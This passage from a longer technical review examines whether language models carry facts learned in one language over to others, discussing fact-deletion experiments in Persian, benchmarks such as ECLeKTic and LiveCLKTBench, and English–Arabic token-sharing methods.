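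Ifergan and colleagues came closest to making that link with a version of Mistral that had further training on Hebrew and English. Its accuracy in Hebrew rose to 18%, but it knew only 13% of those Hebrew facts in English too, and only 10% of edits made in Hebrew carried over to English. This suggests that the model learned new facts from the Hebrew text and kept them mostly separate. However, its English accuracy had fallen to 10%, which would reduce the overlap whatever the source of the Hebrew facts. The developers had also added Hebrew tokens to its vocabulary, so the model may have become better at expressing in Hebrew some things it already knew.

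## Whether a fact taught in one language reaches another

Oji and colleagues tested whether a model needs a fact repeated in each language. They took a model trained on English, trained it further on Persian text with chosen facts removed, and then asked it about those facts in Persian.

Deleting the facts should stop the model from learning them directly in Persian, and offering plausible wrong answers should make shallow cues nearly useless. Any accuracy above chance would then have to come from English.

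### The facts and the questions

The data set, SIFT, has 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations. Of the 500, 386 are about globally known subjects, for example that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and 114 are about subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world. A language model proposed candidates, and a native Persian speaker checked them and replaced many. Oji and colleagues avoided facts that Persian text rarely mentions, since deleting those would change little. They also left out subjects such as Iran and Samsung, which are so common that deleting them would distort the text.

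For each fact, the model assigns probabilities to five versions of a sentence, one true and four false, and the most probable version counts as its answer. Guessing would score 20%. Hard wrong answers resemble the right one. For a capital, they include the country's largest other cities and the capitals of its neighbours, and for an Iranian's birthplace, they are other Iranian cities. Random wrong answers come from other facts in the same relation, so a model can often find an Iranian's birthplace by picking the only Iranian city on the list.

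### Deleting facts from the Persian text

All the models have 572 million parameters. The English model had trained on about 187 billion tokens. Oji and colleagues then trained copies of it on up to 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in about 8 billion tokens of English and code so that it wouldn't forget what it knew. They changed the Persian text in four ways:

- They deleted every sentence that names both the subject and the answer. For Einstein and physics, this meant searching for two Persian forms of his name alongside five Persian terms for physics.
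- They deleted every sentence that names the subject at all.
- They replaced every sentence that names the subject with a neutral one, which contains the name but would be true of any person, city or company.
- As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that names a subject or an answer.

The last two columns, which use hard wrong answers, show how often the model was right in Persian on facts it got right in English and on facts it got wrong in English.

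| Persian training text | Text lost | Persian accuracy, hard | Persian accuracy, random | If right in English | If wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English only) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences deleted | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Subject–answer sentences deleted | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
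| All subject sentences deleted | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject sentences replaced | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Full text, no English training | 0% | 35.0% | 43.8% | 39.0% | 33.0% |

Deleting text at random did no harm, so the other drops come from losing the facts, not from having less text. With only the sentences that pair subject and answer deleted, the model still got 30.1% of the Persian questions right when it got the English version wrong, nearly as many as with the full text. Oji and colleagues think it pieced these facts together across sentences. For example, Einstein's name might appear in one sentence and "he studied physics" in the next.

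Deleting every sentence about the subject lowered that figure to 24.4%, about the same as for the model with no Persian training. Overall accuracy fell to 32.4%. Training on the full Persian text had raised the English model's score by 20.6 points, and only 6.4 of those points, just under a third, remained after the deletion.

### How much of the remainder is transfer

After this deletion, the model answered 258 of the 500 questions correctly in English, and 103 of those correctly in Persian too. That is about 32 more than the 71 it would have answered correctly in Persian at the English-only model's rate of 27.5%.

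Some of the 258 correct English answers must be lucky guesses, which can't transfer to Persian. If the model guesses correctly on a fifth of the facts it doesn't know, it knew about 200 of the facts in English. It could recall between a fifth and a third of those 200 in Persian, depending on whether guesses in Persian succeed 20% or 27.5% of the time. The same calculation gives about 60% for the model trained on the full text, so even that model, which had read the facts in both languages, often failed to produce them in Persian.

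Some of the remainder may arise because some facts are easier than others, not because of transfer. Oji and colleagues argue against this explanation because it predicts that the English-only model would also do better in Persian on the facts it got right in English, and it hardly does. But that model can't read Persian, so it couldn't have used most of the cues that make a Persian question easy. A Persian-only model trained on the same filtered text would be a better comparison, but the study doesn't include one. The Persian-only model trained on the full text showed a gap of 6 points, compared with 15.5 for the model with all subject sentences deleted.

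Another comparison in the table gives stronger support for transfer. The Persian-only model had every fact in its training text and scored 35.0%. The bilingual model had no Persian text about the subjects and scored 32.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 500 questions. English training made up for nearly all of the missing Persian text, though it may have done so partly by improving the model in general, since the bilingual model trained on about four times as much text.

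### Deleting the fact also deletes the name

Deleting every sentence about Einstein also removes his name in Persian script. The name then first appears in the test, and it shares almost no tokens with "Albert Einstein" that could link the two. If facts transfer only after names are matched, the model should fail here.

To test this, the neutral sentences put the names back, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model built a shallow, purely Persian representation of each name, or that the repetitive sentences damaged the model more generally. But when they posed the facts as questions instead of statements, accuracy was higher after replacing the sentences (31.1%, averaged over wordings) than after deleting them (28.2%). With random wrong answers, the figures were 43.7% and 38.0%.

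A sentence that is true of every person also doesn't identify the person the name belongs to. The test needs Persian text that makes clear who Einstein was without giving away the fact being tested. Deleting only the subject–answer sentences comes closest, but the remaining text still reveals some of the facts. A model familiar with the names probably answers correctly in Persian for between 39.9% and 48.9% of the facts it gets right in English.

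### How often English text mentions the subject

With all subject sentences deleted, the model correctly answered in Persian 41.5% of the general facts it got right in English, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The Persian-related subjects are common enough in Persian text but rare in English, where they have a median of 284 mentions. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at about the rate of guessing, while facts about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions transferred at 46% to 51%. Oji and colleagues conclude that strong coverage in English is necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

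The evidence that it is necessary is weak. The model answered only 21.1% of the Persian-related questions correctly in English, which is what guessing would give. Of those 24 correctly answered facts, it got 6 right in Persian. With so few facts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%, a range that includes the rate for general facts. More importantly, the model seems to have learned hardly any of the Persian-related facts in English, so it had almost nothing to transfer.

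The same problem affects the comparison by frequency. When a subject is rarer in English, a larger share of the model's correct English answers are lucky guesses. The measured transfer rate would therefore rise with frequency even if every fact the model had learned were equally likely to transfer. So we don't know whether reading a known fact more often in English makes it easier to recall in Persian.

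The evidence that English coverage isn't sufficient is stronger. For subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, the rate was 51% after the deletion and 82% with the full Persian text. Accuracy also fell on some of the best-known facts in the set. In English, the English-only model correctly answered at least 92% of questions about continents and about which country a city is the capital of. But after the deletion, Persian accuracy fell from 92% to 52% for continents and from 96% to 48% for capitals.

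### Why translated quizzes overstate transfer

Most researchers can't retrain a large model on filtered text, so they can only choose their questions carefully. But the usual choice, a quiz translated from English, is full of well-known facts that a model may have learned separately in each language.

*Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) suggests how much this can inflate scores. The researchers asked models about the births, deaths and homes of 400 real people. They also invented 400 people and taught models about all of them in English and half of them in a second language. They then tested the models on the other half in that second language. When a Llama model with eight billion parameters answered a question about a real person correctly in English, it also answered correctly in Japanese 94% of the time. For the invented people, its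 accuracy was 15% in Japanese, 27% in Chinese, 46% in Italian and 47% in French. No model reached 50% for the invented people in any second language.

The contrast between 94% and 15% is probably exaggerated, because the models learned about the invented people in a short extra round of training on question-and-answer pairs, which may have tied the facts closely to the English wording. Unfamiliar names are a less likely cause here than in the Persian experiment, because the invented people have Polish names, which other languages often leave in their original spelling.

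### ECLeKTic: facts from a single Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for real facts that a model has probably read in only one language. They took Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and had at least 100 views in 2023. For example, German is the only one of the 12 with an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

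Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the opening of each article. Human annotators discarded questions about general knowledge and added any context a foreign reader would need, such as "the Israeli adaptation" for a question about the television series *Survivor*. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. Only 39 come from English articles, so the test mostly measures whether a model can use facts from non-English articles when asked in another language.

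The main score, overall success, is the share of questions a model gets right in both the original language and another one. The transfer score is the share of its right answers in the original language that it also gets right in the other language. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 1.6% and 17.2%. Two months later, Goldman and Shaham reported 52.6% and 77.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a post also called *ECLeKTic* (2025).

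In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) report newer scores for 20 model configurations. They argue that the transfer score partly measures how firmly a model knows a fact in the original language. For example, a model that answers correctly on half of its tries in both German and Korean does equally well in the two languages. But its transfer score is only 50%, because a correct answer in German doesn't make the next answer in Korean more likely to be correct.

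Their alternative, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, uses ten tries per question in each language. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of right answers to question *i* in the original language and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the average share in the other languages, then

$$\text{HAT} = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin when *t* is plotted against *s*. The model in the example would score 1, or 100%.

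| Model | Accuracy outside the original language | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 22.6% | 55.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 4.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 12 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on transfer but only 3 points higher on the HAT score, so most of the 12-point gain seems to come from knowing the facts better in the original language.

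### Whether ECLeKTic understates or overstates transfer

Bajpai and colleagues' argument is one reason to think that tests on rare local facts understate transfer, because a model is more likely to know such facts only weakly. Oji and colleagues similarly object that selecting facts from a single language edition of Wikipedia leaves out the general facts that transferred best in their experiment.

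Goldman and colleagues partly tested this by building a second set of 964 questions from each Wikipedia's most-viewed articles and asking them only in languages that had no article on the subject. Scores should have risen if obscurity had been holding them down, but Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8%, hardly above the original 65.0%, and several other models did worse. These subjects are still popular mainly in some languages, though, so the result is weak evidence about facts as widely known as national capitals.

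ECLeKTic could also overstate transfer, because a language with no article on a subject may still have other text stating the fact. An English page about dubbing might mention Meister, and a model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, may include that page. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such text is scarce.

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the highest scorers, comes fairly close to answering equally well in every language, on facts chosen because they seemed to be unavailable in most of those languages. Either it transfers facts far better than the small Persian models did, or its training data included many of these facts in several languages. Outsiders can't search that data to find out.

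### Facts newer than the model

Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) avoid this uncertainty in *LiveCLKTBench* by using events that happened after a model's training data ends. They collected films, songs and sports matches from at least six months after that date and dropped any that the model could already describe. They then trained six models on documents about the remaining events, written in one of five languages (English, French, Spanish, Japanese or Mandarin), and tested them in the others with multiple-choice questions, such as one about the final score of a baseball game in August 2025.

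Average transfer scores ranged from 57% for OLMo 2 to 75% for Qwen2.5, both with about seven billion parameters. Scores were lower for Japanese and Mandarin than for the European languages in every model. Facts often transferred less well from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English.

These scores look much better than Lasik and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because each question has four options, so guessing alone gives a transfer score of about 25%. Some questions also have answers that are easy to guess, such as whether a pop song is about love and longing. Sports results are harder to guess, and transfer was lowest there, at 47% for Llama 3.1. Judging from Llama's average scores, it got only about a third of the sports questions right even in the language it was trained in, so many of the answers counted as "learned" were probably lucky guesses. Guo and colleagues don't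 report how the models scored before training, which would have shown how much guessing contributes.

### One small model and one distant language

Oji and colleagues tested only Persian, which has a different script from English, so their result doesn't show whether French would need the same repetition. In ECLeKTic, the average HAT score across models was 79% between languages that share a script and 62% between languages that don't. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) also studies the role of script, using ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, a similar set of local questions.

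Their models are also tiny by current standards. Larger models seem to transfer more, but with diminishing returns. Among Gemma 3 models, the HAT score on ECLeKTic rose from 48% at one billion parameters to 64% at 12 billion, and was no higher at 27 billion. Goldman and colleagues found that transfer scores for Qwen 2.5 models plateaued similarly, at around 14 billion parameters. Recent models can also reason before they answer, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's HAT score from 60% to 82%. The Persian experiment measured only which answer a model assigned the highest probability without reasoning first.

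Training on Persian could have made the model forget facts it knew in English before they transferred. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) found that models forget a great deal early in such training if the new text includes no English. Oji and colleagues did include English, and English accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 51.6% in the model trained with all subject sentences deleted. In addition, the transfer rate counts only facts that the model still gets right in English after the Persian training, so forgetting probably explains little of the result.

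The order of training is a more serious concern, because the model had finished learning its English facts before it saw much Persian. In Li and colleagues' experiments on cloned English, aligning two languages helped only if it happened before the model learned the facts. Liu and colleagues likewise concluded that much of the transfer in OLMo took place early in pretraining, while the model was learning from text in all its languages. A model trained on English and Persian together might therefore transfer more. However, when Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and Arabic together from the start, the facts they invented hardly transferred.

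## Whether added alignment carries facts between real languages

The two copies of English differed only in their tokens, but English and Arabic also differ in word order, how words are built, and which meanings a single word can have. If separate tokens are the main obstacle to sharing facts, giving English and Arabic common tokens should work nearly as well as it did for the two copies of English. Gaber and colleagues tested this on English paired with Arabic and with Russian, using the same kind of invented facts.

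### Ordinary training on two languages

Each model trained on equal numbers of tokens in its two languages. The English text came from educational web pages and the Arabic text from machine translations of such pages, but no page appeared in both languages. The Russian text came from ordinary Russian web pages. The researchers spelled the invented names in each language's script, so the two versions of a name shared no tokens.

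At 360 million parameters, the cross-lingual equivalence score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian, so reading a fact in one language gave almost no benefit in the other. Resampling the facts gives the Arabic score a 95% interval from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the true value could well be zero. Training on a second language still helped the bilingual models predict English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone.

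At seven billion parameters, the score for English and Arabic was 5.9%. This again fits poorly with the conclusion of Li and colleagues that alignment emerges by itself in larger models, because their 1.3-billion-parameter model scored far higher with ordinary training. It beat guessing by 20.5 points on Arabic questions about facts taught in English. Reading the facts in Arabic could have raised its accuracy by at most 75 points over guessing, to 100%, so its score was at least 27%.

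Gaber and colleagues take the rise from 0.9% to 5.9% to mean that scale weakens the separation between languages without ending it. That may overstate the effect of scale, because the higher figure lies inside the interval for the smaller model, and the larger model also trained on nearly 20 times as much text. Under the researchers' alternative formula, which allows for accuracy levelling off, the larger model scored lower (0.09%, compared with 0.15%). So these runs give little reason to think that size helps. They also don't refute Li and colleagues, because the two studies divided the training text so differently.

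### Two standard remedies

Gaber and colleagues then tried to align English and Arabic during pretraining in the smaller model. One method was code-switching with a large word-level dictionary. They code-switched 1%, 10% or 60% of documents, replacing each word in those documents with a probability of 1%, 10% or 50%. They stopped code-switching for the last 1,000 of 4,600 training steps to return the model to normal text. The nine combinations scored between −1.2% and 2.2%, with no clear trend. Code-switching had scored 71.8% between the two copies of English.

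The other remedy added a penalty to the training objective when matching passages had different hidden states. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers took the English and Arabic versions of a document and cut both into the same number of chunks, 4 to 250 words long.
2. They assumed that chunks in the same position had the same meaning, which is roughly true of machine translations.
3. They condensed the model's hidden states for each chunk, usually from the fourth of its 32 layers, into one list of numbers.
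4. They penalized the model for the distance between matching lists. In a second version, called a contrastive loss, they also rewarded it for keeping a chunk further from chunks that didn't match.

The best score was 2.5%. Because this is the best of eight noisy results, it probably overstates the benefit.

The researchers kept the invented facts out of the aligned text for both remedies. A developer will have aligned text for only a small part of what a model reads, so it is useful to test whether alignment there helps with the rest. But this also meant that the model never saw the Arabic name of Arqous, the invented spice, matched with the English one. This wasn't a problem for the clones, because the tokenizer cut "Arqous" into the same pieces in both copies of English, and code-switching could align those pieces through the ordinary words that contain them. An Arabic spelling has different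 pieces, and a dictionary of ordinary words doesn't show which Latin letters they stand for.

Matching names directly may therefore help more. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) compared the encoder XLM-R with a version trained further on code-switched text, in which names appeared in other languages. The further-trained version was more consistent across languages, but consistency can rise without any transfer of facts.

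### Alignment that failed or alignment that didn't matter

The scores may be low because the remedies didn't align English and Arabic, or because they did but the alignment didn't help the model share facts. Gaber and colleagues report the similarity of embeddings only for the copies of English, so we can't tell which from their results.

In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured both alignment and factual accuracy. They trained models with about 98 million parameters on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. In a third of the text, a language model had swapped some words for foreign ones, and in another third it had translated about half of the sentences. The models trained on the mixed text first and unmixed text last. These models matched an English or Chinese sentence with its translation 61.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% for models trained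 on the same documents without mixing. Inserting random foreign words instead didn't align the languages in this way.

Factual accuracy didn't improve. On questions from a set that Qi and colleagues had built, the models averaged 20.3% with mixing and 21.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. In Chinese, the figures were 15.9% and 17.4%. So code-switching can align distant languages without measurably improving factual accuracy. However, the researchers gave each model extra training on such questions in the language of the test, and 100 million words may contain few of the facts, so there may have been little to transfer.

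The kind of code-switching also seems to matter. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn, 2026) used a dictionary to replace about 10% of words, much as was done for English and Arabic. English and Dutch became better aligned, but in models of English and Chinese, scores on Chinese tests of grammar and common sense fell by about four points under all four replacement schemes. Words chosen without regard to their sentence probably fit worse when the two languages differ in structure.

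Li and colleagues' best method was to align words before pretraining, and neither remedy for English and Arabic resembled it. Aligning cloned English during pretraining hadn't improved recall in their experiments either, so the low scores for English and Arabic aren't evidence against aligning the languages before pretraining.

### Writing Arabic in English tokens

Instead of bringing separate embeddings closer together, Gaber and colleagues next gave English and Arabic the same tokens. They call the method word-wise translation. A language model first translated every distinct word in seven million Arabic documents, without context, which produced a dictionary of about 11 million entries. A program then rewrote the Arabic training text by three rules:

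- It replaced each Arabic word with its English translation and kept the Arabic word order.
- When several Arabic words had the same translation, it added a number to tell them apart, such as "dog" and "dog1". About 82% of the replaced words needed no number.
- It spelled any word missing from the dictionary in Latin letters, one for each Arabic letter. Only 0.3% of the words in running text needed this.

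The Arabic for "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The rules are reversible, so a program can turn the model's output back into Arabic script. The text keeps Arabic grammar and word choice, but the Arabic word for "knowledge" now has exactly the same embedding as the English one.

The table gives the equivalence scores. The last three rows are variations on the method, described below.

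| Training | Arabic, 360 million | Arabic, 7 billion | Russian, 360 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| Code-switching, best result | 2.2% | – | – |
| Penalty on hidden states, best result | 2.5% | – | – |
| Word-by-word translation | 12.6% | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Shuffled dictionary | 3.0% | – | 3.6% |
| Latin letters only | −0.3% | – | – |
| Partial replacement | 1.6% | – | – |

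Word-by-word translation is the only treatment in the table that clearly helped. In the smaller Arabic model, it beat ordinary training by 11.7 points, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 16.1. The paper also describes this as a 14-fold improvement, but that ratio means little because the measured baseline was only 0.9% and the true baseline may be zero.

The benefit was larger from Arabic to English than from English to Arabic. When the question was in English, reading a fact in Arabic helped 17.9% as much as reading it in English. When the question was in Arabic, reading the fact in English helped only 7.3% as much as reading it in Arabic, so a developer would need about 14 English exposures to match one Arabic exposure. The researchers think this is because every token in the rewritten Arabic also occurs in English, while many English tokens never occur in the rewritten Arabic.

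### Shared tokens need shared meanings

The last three rows of the table help explain why the method worked. For the first of these, the researchers shuffled the dictionary so the shared tokens no longer shared meanings, and the score fell to 3.0%. The result was similar for Russian, as it had been for the shuffled copy of English.

Next, they spelled all of the Arabic in Latin letters without translating it, and the score was −0.3%. Other researchers have proposed such respelling to improve models in languages with non-Latin scripts. Gaber and colleagues point out that it has worked mostly between related languages, where it reveals words that look alike and have the same meaning. English and Arabic share few such words.

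For partial replacement, the program replaced only the Arabic words whose translation matched them token for token and left the rest in Arabic script, so the text didn't get longer. The shared tokens made up 8% of the vocabulary, 47% of the English text and 35% of the Arabic text. Sharing this same set of tokens gave a score of 51.7% between two copies of English, but 1.6% between English and Arabic. The lower coverage of the Arabic text probably explains part of this difference, but hardly all.

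### Differences that remain when the tokens are shared

The researchers also gave the rewritten Arabic its own copies of the English tokens and tied only a fixed share of the numbers in each pair of embeddings, as they had done for the clones.

| Share of each embedding tied | Two copies of English | English and rewritten Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
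| 99% | 99.1% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 100% (by definition) | 12.6% |

Tying half of each embedding was enough for most facts to transfer between the clones, but it had almost no effect on transfer between English and Arabic. With 90% of each embedding tied, the Arabic score was about three quarters of what full sharing achieved. The differences between English and Arabic therefore seem to limit how well facts transfer even when every token is shared, and to increase the amount of sharing the model needs to get near that limit.

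With fully shared tokens, a model can't distinguish an English word from its Arabic translation, so someone has to choose the output language in advance. Partial tying would give each token a few separate numbers for each language, which would let the model represent which language it is using but slightly reduce transfer.

The 12.6% result is stronger evidence against the claim that similar embeddings are enough than the near-zero scores are. The near-zero scores could be explained by poor alignment between English and Arabic. For the 12.6% result, nearly every Arabic word in running text has an English embedding, and most of a fact's value still fails to transfer. Gaber and colleagues describe separate tokens as what "gates" the sharing of facts, with linguistic differences only dampening it, but judging by their own figures, the dampening seems severe.

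Several things could be responsible. The model's hidden states depend on word order as well as embeddings, and "the languages the disjoint" isn't English word order. A single written word in Arabic can include an article, a preposition and a pronoun, so it may become several English tokens. A dictionary that ignores context also translates every sense of a word the same way, which will often be wrong.

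The invented names may be a further obstacle. A made-up name is unlikely to be in the dictionary, so the program would spell it letter by letter. Because written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, the Arabic for "London" would become "lndn". An invented name would probably differ just as much from its English spelling and so have different tokens, even though the surrounding words were shared.

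The second set of facts, about people with common names, provides a rough check on whether unmatched names were the main obstacle, because the dictionary should contain most of those names. If unmatched names were the main obstacle, word-by-word translation should have scored higher on this set, but it scored 8.7%, compared with 1.3% for ordinary training. The scores on this set are noisy, so names could still matter, but they are unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

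Russian did better than Arabic, although the Russian text was not translated from English and more Russian words needed numbers. This may be because Russian grammar is closer to English, but comparing two languages with separate dictionaries can't show which difference matters.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Word-by-word translation lengthened the average Arabic document by 30%, from 709 tokens to 921, and the average Russian one by 23%. Much of the extra length comes from the added numbers, and without them the Russian text would be slightly shorter than the original. Because the researchers fixed the total number of tokens, the model was trained on about 23% fewer Arabic documents. The invented facts still appeared as many times as before, so the reduction probably didn't inflate the scores. The model predicted Arabic text about as well as before and English text slightly better,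 but every Arabic answer would take more tokens to produce.

The Arabic training text was machine-translated from English, so it probably keeps some of the English sentence structure. That should make it easier to connect to English than natural Arabic would be, so 12.6% may be too high for natural Arabic. The Russian result shows that the method doesn't depend on translated text.

As with the clones, each score comes from one training run, but it is somewhat reassuring that scores improved across two languages and two model sizes.

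The choice of formula makes a larger difference. Under the alternative that allows accuracy to level off, word-by-word translation raised the smaller model's Arabic score only from 0.15% to 0.49%. Even a score of 0.49% implies a noticeable gain in accuracy, because the formula's curve rises very steeply at first. At that score, 1,000 exposures in the other language are worth about five in the language of the question, and the formula assigns those five about a quarter of the accuracy gained from 1,000 in the language of the question. Fitting a straight line to this curve, using the same 16 groups of facts, would give a score of about 11%, close to the reported 12.6%.

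The two formulas differ more for ordinary training. A value of 0.15% would correspond to a straight-line score of about 5%, but the reported score is 0.9%. If the curve is right, word-by-word translation added about six points instead of twelve. Under either formula, word-by-word translation helped, but reading a fact in the other language still helped far less than reading it in the language of the question.

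### Word substitution and benchmark scores

In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues at Apple (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about a treatment much like code-switching. Their method, LINK, is meant to improve models in languages with little text. A program replaces words in English training text with translations from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, and leaves the text in the other language unchanged. The program ignores grammar, so a recipe might begin "Kombinieren der Lamm mit der Zwiebel mixture".

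The training text was 97.5% English and 2.5% the other language, which the researchers limited to about 340 million distinct tokens. They altered 90% of the English text and tried to replace up to 70% of its words, but replaced only about half of the words because the dictionaries had gaps. The table compares ordinary training with LINK for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Language | Average on all tests | Easier science questions | Average in English |
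|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43.5% → 44.5% | 38.0% → 40.3% | 56.2% → 54.5% |
| French | 44.5% → 45.2% | 38.4% → 39.8% | 57.0% → 53.6% |
| Chinese | 47.8% → 49.0% | 39.7% → 41.8% | 56.0% → 54.7% |
| Hindi | 38.4% → 39.6% | 33.3% → 35.0% | 57.2% → 53.7% |

The average gain was about one point, while English scores fell by one to four points. Altering only the scientific part of the English text, less than 5% of the total, mostly avoided the drop in English and kept some of the gain, except in Hindi, where there was no gain on average. The German model also reached the ordinary model's final score on the science questions in half as many training steps.

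Results were mixed for languages that actually have little text. At 1.3 billion parameters, LINK didn't help in Amharic, where a model trained without any English did best. The program could replace only 13% of words in Amharic and 6% in Igbo because the dictionaries were so small. One of the tests in these languages had only 100 questions, so small differences in its scores mean little.

Sedova and colleagues describe these gains as knowledge transfer, but they didn't control how often any fact appeared in either language. A model could answer more German questions correctly because it had carried facts over from English or because it understood German better. The second explanation is plausible because the altered English text contained roughly 20 times as many German words as the German text. All the models scored close to chance on Global MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects,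 so those results can't help distinguish between the two explanations.

Li and colleagues found that replacing words without first aligning the languages made their model clearly better at predicting text in cloned English but hardly improved its recall of facts taught in English.

Sedova and colleagues also tested altering all of the English text except the scientific part. If the model had benefited mainly from reading scientific facts half in German, the gain on science questions should have disappeared. Instead, German accuracy was 40.5%, about the same as with the main method, and Hindi accuracy was slightly higher. Either the model learned more German words and so understood the questions better, or alignment learned from other topics helped it use scientific facts from English. Gaber and colleagues looked for the second effect by keeping the invented facts out of the mixed text, and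 they found almost none in Arabic.

General benchmarks are a poor way to decide between these explanations, because they can miss large changes in how well a model connects two languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models on English paired with French, German or Spanish, and removed every document that mixed languages, about 2% of the text. Translation quality fell by more than half, from 22.3 to 9.8 on a standard scale, but scores on tests of understanding and reasoning, including some of those used for LINK, changed by at most 4%. Restoring the documents that contained translations raised translation quality to 20.2, while restoring the code-switched documents, which were five times as numerous, raised it only to 12.4.

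LINK's results and the low equivalence scores could both be right even if LINK does transfer facts. LINK's training text contains 39 times as much English as German. Suppose a scientific fact is equally common in both languages, so the model is trained on it 39 times in English for each time in German. If word substitution raised the value of an English exposure from 1% to 2% of a German one, the model would gain as much as from seeing the fact about 40% more often in German. That could raise a benchmark score by a point or two, but a change from 1% to 2% in the equivalence score would be too small to distinguish from noise.

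## Script, vocabulary or grammar: which kind of closeness matters

Gaber and colleagues' results for Arabic and Russian couldn't show which difference from English mattered most. Adding more languages helps less than we might expect, because different kinds of closeness tend to go together. For example, Spanish and Catalan both descend from Latin, use the same alphabet, have similar word order, share many words and spell most names the same way. Their speakers also write about many of the same people and places. If a model gives the same answers in both languages, any of these similarities could be the reason.

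Even a clear effect of script on consistency would have several possible explanations. A shared alphabet gives two languages shared tokens. It also lets names keep their spelling, so "Berlin" looks the same in Indonesian as in English, but not in Greek. Or the alphabet may have no effect, and languages that use the Latin alphabet may have more text about the same subjects.

### Correlations with ancestry and vocabulary

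In 2023, Qi and colleagues compared several kinds of closeness between pairs of languages drawn from a set of 53. They took similarity scores for grammar, ancestry, geography and sound system from linguistic databases. To measure vocabulary overlap, they ran translations of the same 2,000 sentences through each model's tokenizer, then divided the number of tokens that occur in both languages by the number that occur in either. The table shows how each score correlated with RankC, their measure of how similarly a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages.

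| Model | Grammar | Ancestry | Geography | Sound system | Vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-3b | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| mT5-large | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.65 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Vocabulary overlap was the best predictor of consistency in every model and accounted for about 40% of the variation. Qi and colleagues concluded that facts may pass between languages mainly in a shallow way, through shared tokens. Their example comes from Russian and Ukrainian, BLOOM's most consistent pair. Asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM answered "London" in Russian but "Moscow" in Ukrainian. Overall vocabulary overlap between the two languages was 0.76, but between these two questions it was only 0.17.

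These are separate correlations, so they don't show how well overlap would predict consistency among language pairs with the same script or ancestry. Overlap could also raise RankC without knowledge passing between languages. If English and Spanish both use the token "Microsoft", a model may rank it highly in both because it is a common token. The correlation was indeed higher, at 0.69 to 0.74, when Qi and colleagues measured overlap on the test questions themselves.

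Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) repeated the overlap analysis in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* on newer models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For questions whose source language was English, the correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. But each correlation rests on about a dozen languages, several of which, such as Hebrew, share almost no tokens with English. The result may therefore reflect little more than whether a language uses the Latin alphabet.

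The results for other source languages varied widely. Overlap explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy when the source language was French, but 0.03% when it was Japanese. The French figure comes from only 45 data points. Japanese shares few tokens with most of the other languages, so overlap could explain little of the variation.

### Model size

Qi and colleagues also found that larger models were hardly more consistent. From the smallest of four BLOOM models (560 million parameters) to the largest (three billion), average accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but RankC changed by only about two points. We would expect this if consistency depends on shared tokens, since adding parameters doesn't give two languages more tokens in common.

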